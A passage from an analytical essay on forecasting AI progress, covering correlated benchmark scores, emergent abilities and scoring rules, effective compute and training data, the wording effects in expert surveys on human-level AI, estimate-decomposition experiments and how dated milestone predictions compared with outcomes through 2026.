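| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

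By comparison, Krakauer gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for people taking a range of intelligence tests. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what the human figure means. Some think a single mental capacity causes the correlations, while others think the tests draw on overlapping skills.

The correlations between test scores across models also have explanations that don't apply to people. Developers release models in sequence and try to make each one better than the last, so later models tend to score higher on every test. Most models learn from much the same internet text. Developers also know the popular tests and work to raise their scores on them. Suppose a company had ten teams, each improving its models on a different test by methods that didn't help with the other nine. If all ten teams made steady progress, the scores would be almost perfectly correlated across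 the company's models, even though no method improved more than one ability.

Kearns raises a different objection, that the dominant factor in these analyses is largely a proxy for model size. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a distinct reasoning ability, but it supports the argument that one method improved many abilities. Making a model bigger is a single change, and by Kearns's account it explains most of the shared improvement.

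The best evidence against the ten-teams explanation comes from comparing models within the families that Ruan and colleagues studied. Models in a family usually share a recipe and differ mainly in how much computation went into them. Ruan and colleagues also used only base models, which have finished pretraining but have not had the later training that prepares them for particular uses. In each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation, and the line accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. If the gains had come from ten teams with ten separate methods, adding computation alone would not have produced this pattern.

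None of these analyses can show how far the shared factor extends. Every test in Ruan and colleagues' table consists of written questions, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to physical tasks such as picking up a cup. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular tests measure the same thing. If so, adding more of them makes the evidence look broader than it is.

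The shared factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 percent of the variation in eight models' scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Those models dated from 2023 and early 2024. The first component explained only 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The change would be important if it is real, but Krakauer treats it as provisional. With only four models, even random scores would often give a first component that explained more than 50 percent of the variation.

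### Why steady gains can look sudden

Specialists didn't see the general method coming partly because a smooth fall in prediction error can produce an abrupt gain on a task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called these abilities emergent, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

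Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that most of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only for a completely correct answer. The model then succeeds with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
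|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the first column rises from 50 to 80 percent, the second hardly moves. Over the next 19 points, the model goes from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for answers with most of the digits right, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed up under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

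Wei replied that people who ask for a sum want the right answer, and a nearly right one is of little use to them. This is a fair point, and it is compatible with Schaeffer's, because the underlying skill improves gradually but can still become useful all at once. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on some emergent tasks the loss was falling while accuracy was still at chance.

Ruan and colleagues found that the apparent jumps also arose because the original comparisons included very few models. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep curve and a sudden jump look the same. They tested four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: two in arithmetic, one in unscrambling words and one in answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models, all four followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could often predict where the steep part would begin using only models that scored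 slightly above chance.

This could easily have misled the people Hanson asked. A specialist who judged a subfield by how many complete problems its programs could solve would have reported almost no progress while the programs' success rate on each step rose from 50 to 80 percent. Hanson would then have extrapolated that near-zero rate over centuries.

However, a specialist who had tracked the loss would not have known which abilities to expect either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Ruan and colleagues' method works only once some models already do a little better than chance on a task, and in 2012 no model did so on most of the relevant tasks.

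### Computation and better algorithms

A company can reduce a model's prediction error by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. Researchers combine the two into a single quantity called effective compute, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

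Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter on that post pointed out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones could have used more.

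Kaplan has much better data than any outsider, though his statement covers only one company's models. Outsiders have to infer the rate of algorithmic progress from published models, often without knowing how much computation went into them. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The collection's author's best guess is that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

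"Algorithmic progress" is also a misleading name, because much of it comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements to the models and training methods.

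If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year would give a factor of a million over the same period. Some of the difference must come from the training that follows pretraining (post-training), which Patel and Han didn't study. Some may come from the size of their models, which used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for very large models, and that the main benefit of better model designs was to make training at that scale possible.

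Some algorithms save much more computation in large models than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computation. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, the researchers estimated an overall efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. They attributed most of it to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The exact number is unreliable because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

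Some algorithms help much more at large scale, so nobody can cleanly divide progress into a share for computation and a share for algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that such algorithms can have little benefit, or even do harm, in small training runs. A researcher with a small budget might therefore try a new design, see no improvement and reasonably drop it. This helps explain why some language researchers dismissed the transformer, and it fits Hanson's own observation that people can't discover certain algorithms until computers become cheap enough.

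If the two changes account for most of the gain in efficiency, that is evidence against Hanson's theory of many small tools, because each change improves translation, programming and question answering at once. The gains from data are harder to classify. Filtering junk out of web pages should help with almost everything, but adding a million artificial algebra problems will mostly help with algebra.

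### Training for particular tasks

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Mowshowitz noticed that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. OpenAI's models became far more capable during that time, so Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all the gains came from post-training and from teaching models to reason before answering.

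Kaplan's figures for Anthropic support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses (a measure of prediction error) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The comparisons are rough because the evaluators didn't use the same settings for every model, but they still rule out the simplest explanation, that lower prediction error produced all the new abilities.

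Much of the rest came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right or whether code runs. Companies therefore have good reason to concentrate on these subjects, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly at them.

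Whether this counts as a general method depends partly on the definition. The technique is the same for every subject, but somebody has to supply the problems for each one. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that developers aim much of their training data at the tasks they want models to do well. Hanson suspected that good AI systems were good mainly because somebody had put a lot of work into them. That now looks at least half right, but in 2012 people did that work on separate programs in separate subfields, whereas today a few companies put it all into the same model.

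The timing of recent gains offers some evidence that reinforcement learning improves many abilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on an index of many tests had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist found that the rate of progress had about doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. A plausible explanation is that both companies adopted the same technique at different times, though each also changed many other things in those years.

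A company could settle much of this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the mathematics and programming problems and one without, and testing both on law, medicine and translation. If the first model did much better at all three, those problems would have taught it something general. Outsiders mostly see only the finished models, in which computation, data and targeted training have all increased together, so no analysis of the scores can fully separate their effects.

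In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early that year than it did from 2022 to 2025. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent, which sounds like a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do.

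A return to progress through a single general method is only one possible explanation for the fall in loss. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. The sample is all code, so the loss could also have fallen partly because OpenAI put more code into the training text, which would be a targeted improvement. Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

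Physical tasks remain the clearest limit on the general method. Robots have little recorded data to learn from, and even the best general robot models of 2025 fell well short of people. A forecaster in 2016 who took Sutton's lesson to mean that all subfields would advance together would have predicted progress in translation much better than Hanson did, but would probably have expected capable household robots years too early.

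## Experiments on question wording and on splitting an estimate into parts

Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked as well as on what they know about AI. Hanson asked for a fraction instead of a date, and about subfields instead of AI as a whole. Survey designers and psychologists have tested such choices by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Large random groups should hold similar beliefs, so any big difference in their answers must come from the questions.

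### Asking for years or for probabilities

Every round of the ESPAI has tested the effect of question wording. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks in how many years HLMI will have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half get the fixed-years wording, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents keep the same wording throughout to avoid confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" if asked when the chance will reach 50 percent, and "50 percent" if asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

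In 2023, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50 percent probability after 17 years for the 875 people asked to give years, and after 34 years for the 837 asked to give probabilities. The change of wording therefore moved the forecast by 17 years, whereas the combined forecast had moved by 13 years since the 2022 survey, which took place before ChatGPT's release.

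AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving within 40 years when asked for a date, but only a 30 percent chance of arriving by then when asked for a probability. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern in tests on Mechanical Turk, a website where the public does small paid tasks, so it isn't unique to AI researchers.

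Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the wording effect again in a survey from late 2019. They used an easier definition of human level, under which machines can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Researchers given the fixed-probabilities wording gave timelines 57 percent shorter than those given the other wording, so a wait of 30 years would become about 13. In a statistical model that included both wording and personal characteristics, only wording significantly predicted a researcher's answer.

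One possible reason is that asking for the year when HLMI becomes 50 percent likely implies that such a year will come, while asking for a probability makes it easier for a sceptic to answer with a number near zero. Grace and colleagues noted after the first survey that psychologists had documented similar differences but offered "no clear guidance" on which wording gives more accurate predictions. They have since given the two wordings equal weight. That is a fair way to report the answers, but there is no reason to think a figure midway between the two results is more likely to be right than either one.

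### Asking about tasks or occupations

The ESPAI's two definitions of human-level AI produce a much bigger gap. The combined date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For full automation of labour, it was 2138, 2164 and 2116 in the same surveys. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

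The gap is just as obvious in the raw medians, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. The table's 2016 figures come from AI Impacts, and its 2023 figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | Full automation, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | Full automation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
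| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% | Not asked | 10% |

In 2016, researchers thought HLMI a thousand times as likely as full automation within 20 years. By 2023 the ratio had fallen to 15.

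People in the HLMI group read the definition and answered, while people in the other group answered a block of questions, which the 2022 questionnaire divided into seven parts (AI Impacts, 2022). They first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be replaced and gave a date for it. They gave a date for all occupations last.

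In 2016, the median estimates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the last occupation could be automated were 50, 100 and 200 years. For all occupations they were 50, 90 and 200 years. People seem to have answered the question about all occupations with their date for the hardest job they could think of, which is sensible. The HLMI question also covers every task, but nobody had asked that group to think of the hardest one. That group's median for all tasks was 40 years, shorter than the other group's median of 50 years for automating the work of AI researchers alone.

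This supports the idea that thinking through particular jobs pushes forecasts later. Grace and colleagues list it as one of several possible explanations and don't choose between them. Another is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. But that could explain a seventy-year gap only if the typical respondent expected something like a world war to delay AI for most of a lifetime.

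Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Their own answers count against this. When Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that people expected to go last, the biggest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to be able to replace surgeons twenty years before AI researchers. (AI researchers may, of course, have a high opinion of how difficult their own job is.)

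The possibility that people confused feasibility with adoption is harder to dismiss. Both definitions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, customers and licensing rules, and Grace and colleagues suspected from their trial interviews that some people had these in mind. A further experiment could separate the explanations by asking people to estimate dates for the four jobs before answering the HLMI question. If their HLMI dates jumped by decades, the job questions would be responsible. If the dates hardly moved, the definition would be the more likely cause.

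The experiment provides no evidence that the later dates are more realistic. Hanson would probably still prefer them, because he trusted judgements about concrete work more than judgements about AI in the abstract.

Adamczewski recommends treating the two definitions as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He argues that readers will otherwise pick the number they like. He found seven articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the date for HLMI. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but the pooled forecast may match the views of hardly anyone in the survey. Even for full automation alone, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. He also concedes that because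 wording affects the answers so much, a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided.

Grace and colleagues left the 2023 answers to the fraction-of-distance question out of their 2024 paper but included a result from them in the journal version of October 2025. The median respondent's subfield would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. They consider 19 years an overestimate because most respondents had seen progress speed up. Their printed formula also doesn't subtract the years a respondent had already worked, so if they used it as printed, the remaining wait is even shorter. The question that had given Hanson estimates of centuries now gave an earlier date than asking about HLMI directly, so splitting AI into subfields evidently doesn't lead to late dates by itself.

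### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Nobody knows the true date of HLMI, so none of these tests can measure accuracy. Psychologists have avoided this problem by asking people to estimate numbers that the experimenters could look up. In the earliest of these studies, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. The other estimated several parts of each quantity, from which the experimenters calculated the total. They concluded that splitting a problem improves judgement, especially when people know little about the answer.

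MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found that splitting an estimate into parts helped, using 16 similar problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reexamined both studies to find out when splitting helps. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that is ten times too high or too low scores 10.

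In the 1988 study, splitting the estimate into parts cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 on six problems that had very large answers and on which people disagreed widely. On five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of marriages, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. In the 1975 study, splitting cut the ratio from 18 to 5.7 on the three problems with the largest and most uncertain answers.

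People have very little feeling for large numbers, and the 1975 paper accidentally illustrates this. It reported that people had sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station in a chewing-gum contest. The correct figure was 66.5 million. None of the authors caught the mistake in proof, and other researchers later repeated the number without questioning it.

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper in Oregon. Some estimated each quantity directly and others estimated its parts. The quantities are for the United States, except for wheat.

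| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
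| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting clearly works for some problems. It improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, though it worsened three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong report an approximately twentyfold gain on the large numbers, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, and only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own.

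Splitting an estimate into parts can fail, as the estimates of Argentine immigration show. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so they were multiplying several bad guesses instead of making one. Splitting is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors are not all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the product is only 4 percent too low.

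By these standards, Hanson's target was uncertain enough to make splitting worth trying, but AI subfields were a poor choice of parts. They were hardly easier to estimate than the whole, and several of the estimates were wrong because the specialists had left out the same general method.

An experiment on software is closer to the problem of forecasting research progress, because the participants estimated how long work would take. Connolly and Dean (1997) had student programmers estimate the effort that programming assignments would need, either as a whole or piece by piece, and compared the estimates with the hours the students actually spent. Estimating piece by piece improved accuracy on only one of the two assignments. The students were also overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the true figure 98 percent of the time but did so only about 60 percent of the time. If people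 misjudge how long it will take to write a program they are about to start, splitting a decades-long research problem into parts is unlikely to make its length predictable.

### Listing ways and listing conditions

When people estimate probabilities instead of quantities, splitting can push the answer in a predictable direction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one such effect in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and different descriptions of the same event bring different evidence to mind. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), and the judged probability that *A* is true instead of an alternative *B* is

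*P* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Listing the separate ways *A* could happen brings more evidence to mind, so their supports usually add up to more than the support of *A* described in general terms.

Suppose a forecaster gives a support of 3 to "AI reaches human level by 2040" and 7 to "it doesn't". The judged probability is 3/10, or 30 percent. Someone then asks separately about AI reaching human level by 2040 through larger models, through a new design and in some other way, and the forecaster gives these 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The total is 5, so the probability rises to 5/12, or 42 percent, although the forecaster has learned nothing about AI in between.

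Tversky and Koehler found that students gave higher total estimates for causes of death when they judged the causes separately. The students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 percent on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73 percent, which was closer to the true share of about 92 percent. Listing accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately raised that estimate from 32 percent to 53 percent, which was much further from the true share of about 8 percent.

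Listing conditions that must *all* hold usually lowers the estimate instead. Suppose a forecaster would say, if asked directly, that there is a 50 percent chance a robot will be able to run a household by 2040. Someone then names six abilities the robot needs, such as seeing in poor light and handling wet dishes, and the forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance. None of these answers sounds pessimistic, but multiplying them gives 0.8^6, or 26 percent. With ten abilities, the result would be 11 percent.

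Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. If one method produces most of the abilities, achieving the first makes the others much more likely. With 80 percent for the first and 95 percent for each of the other five, the result is 62 percent, compared with 26 percent when the abilities were treated as unrelated.

A forecaster can therefore raise or lower a probability by choosing what to list. Hanson's list mixes conditions (abilities such as language) with alternative routes to intelligence (ideas about how to build it), as McCluskey's objection to the median implies.

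### Percentages in software projects

Managers of software projects regularly ask what percentage of the work is done, a question very like Hanson's. The answers are widely considered unreliable. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that programmers describe their code as 90 percent finished for half of the total coding time.

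Hanson's formula can be very misleading when a team overestimates its progress. If a team reports that it is 90 percent done after nine months, the formula gives a remaining time of 9/0.9 − 9, or one month. If the team is actually only halfway, it needs another nine months.

In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988), Tarek Abdel-Hamid used a computer simulation to study why software projects stall at a reported 90 percent complete. He traced the problem to two habits that reinforce each other. Managers underestimate the size of the job, and early on, when they have little finished software to inspect, they judge progress by how much of the planned effort the team has used. A manager who expects a job to take ten months will then report it 90 percent complete after nine, whatever state the program is in. The reported figure stalls once testing reveals the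 remaining work.

In the subfields where the forecast clearly failed, the AI researchers in Hanson's sample made the opposite mistake. They reported too little progress, or at least implied far too long a wait. They had no schedule to compare their progress with, and after twenty years they knew the unsolved problems very well. Software teams also rarely find that someone outside the project has built a tool that does most of the remaining work. Both groups had to guess the size of the whole job, and a percentage doesn't show that guess. For someone who believes AGI is already 80 percent finished, as OpenAI executives reportedly do, stalled software projects are probably the more relevant warning.

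### Consistency and accuracy

Grace and colleagues count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts, including the averages. They cite an even more extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

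Inconsistent answers put a minimum on the error. If HLMI and full automation are the same event, there is only one best estimate of the year by which it has an even chance of happening. The 2023 answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. These are 69 years apart, so at least one must be more than 34 years from the best estimate. We can't tell from the gap which one, and both could be badly wrong.

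Agreement between wordings is also weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. In 2016, the fraction and date questions led to the same estimated year, but the same kinds of people answered both and had the same blind spots.

The studies of film packs and wheat did measure accuracy, but the correct answers were already in reference books. Knowing enough about farming and arithmetic would let a person estimate the wheat harvest correctly, but a researcher can know everything about the current state of AI and still get its future wrong. Finding out which way of asking about AI works best requires comparing the answers with what happened, which isn't yet possible for HLMI and full automation. The ESPAI also asked when AI would reach much smaller achievements, such as writing a good school essay or folding laundry, and some of the predicted dates have now passed.

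## How dated predictions scored against events

The 2016 ESPAI asked about 32 of these narrow milestones, which also included winning at poker and proving new theorems. The 2022 and 2023 rounds asked about them again. AI has reached several of them, some of them decades earlier than respondents predicted, so the answers can be scored.

### The 2016 and 2022 panels

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the first two rounds in 2023. He compared the median date for each milestone with the year in which AI first did the task, relying partly on three judges. The 2016 panel did well, with six dates too early and six too late by his count, as expected of unbiased guesses. The panel had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

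By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the 2022 panel had predicted. It reached eight of them before the year by which the panel had given it even a 10 percent chance of doing so.

The 2022 panel gave future dates for some milestones that had already been met. Pluribus, a poker program, beat top players in 2019, and the judges agreed that this was good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the panel put that milestone in 2027. AI Impacts had left finished milestones on the list to keep the two surveys identical, and respondents may have assumed that they were misreading the question. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey closed. In the judges' view, it met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

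The contrast between the panels is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. The earliest date the 2022 panel gave was 2024, so none of its dates could have proved too early by 2023. The 2016 panel's good record also depends on which answers a scorer uses. Alexander used the dates people gave when asked for a year. Grace and colleagues combined those with the answers of people asked for probabilities, which moves the predicted date for the essay milestone from 2023 to 2026. Alexander also counted two milestones, transcribing accented speech and showing a filmed scene from a new angle, as achieved in his first table but not in his second. Without them, the 2016 panel was too late on four milestones instead of six.

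It is also harder to show that a date was too early than that it was too late. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 that a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A program that beats the best poker players proves that poker was feasible, but the lack of one that beats the best players of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a slingshot, is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible unless a big lab has seriously tried to build one.

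### Giving the same delay every time

Alexander's explanation for the 2022 panel's failure starts from Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Thirty years sounds hopeful, and nobody will ask which current project will deliver it. He suggests that researchers dated the small milestones the same way, giving a few years to tasks that sounded easy, five to ten to medium ones and about fifty to hard ones, regardless of when someone asked.

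Suppose a researcher always answers "six years" when asked how long AI will take to do a moderately hard task. That answer predicts 2022 if given in 2016, and 2028 if given in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first prediction is one year too early and the second is five years too late, even though the researcher followed the same habit both times.

The median date moved three years later between the two surveys. Every date would have moved six years later if respondents had followed this habit strictly, and none would have moved if they had held firm beliefs and learned nothing new. Some of the movement was sensible. The 2016 panel expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022, and when robots still couldn't, the 2022 panel had to name a later year. Poker is better evidence for Alexander's explanation, because its date moved from 2019 to 2027 after a program had already succeeded.

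Respondents also made some large revisions. Between the two surveys, they brought forward the date for proving publishable theorems by 29 years, for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 years, and for writing a bestselling novel by 14 years. Over the following year, which included ChatGPT's release, the 32 dates moved one year earlier on average, whereas a standard delay would have moved them one year later. The forecast for HLMI, however, moved by 13 years in the same period. It seems odd that the evidence changed researchers' minds so much more about the distant goal than about the nearby ones.

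### The milestones in December 2026

The table updates the scores for a few milestones. The 2016 dates are the combined dates from Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 dates come from Alexander.

| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | Good enough in 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2026, if people may choose the problems |
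| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked (2023 panel: 2050) | 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2024 | Not yet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | Still well short in 2025 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2027 | Still well short in 2025 |

The biggest errors are in mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about solving long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The panel gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, three years later than the date it gave for machines that do every task better than people.

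It took three years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

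Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes Alpöge's part as judicious and patient prompting, so the model did not work entirely alone. A strict judge might count that against the result, but it hardly accounts for a difference of 24 years. On 6 October OpenAI had also announced 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem. These very nearly meet the older milestone about publishable theorems, but that milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and people had posed these problems.

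Other forecasters did better than the ESPAI panel but were still far off. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The median answer from 17 people to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was also 2035. That question is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

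By contrast, the 2016 panel was too optimistic about physical tasks, by at least one year for LEGO and at least three for laundry. The general robot models of 2025 still performed well below people, and they needed practice on each new task, so they couldn't build whatever LEGO set they were handed.

Researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry almost 38 years before it could do publishable mathematics, but the mathematics arrived first, or at least at about the same time. Alexander had found the same weakness in the 2022 answers, where the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Shortening all the predicted waits would not fix the forecasts, because it would make the dates for household robots even worse.

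### Forecasting test scores a year ahead

Test scores are easier to check than milestones because checking them doesn't require a judge. In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters win money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. The table gives their predictions for the first year.

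| Test | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school, university and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

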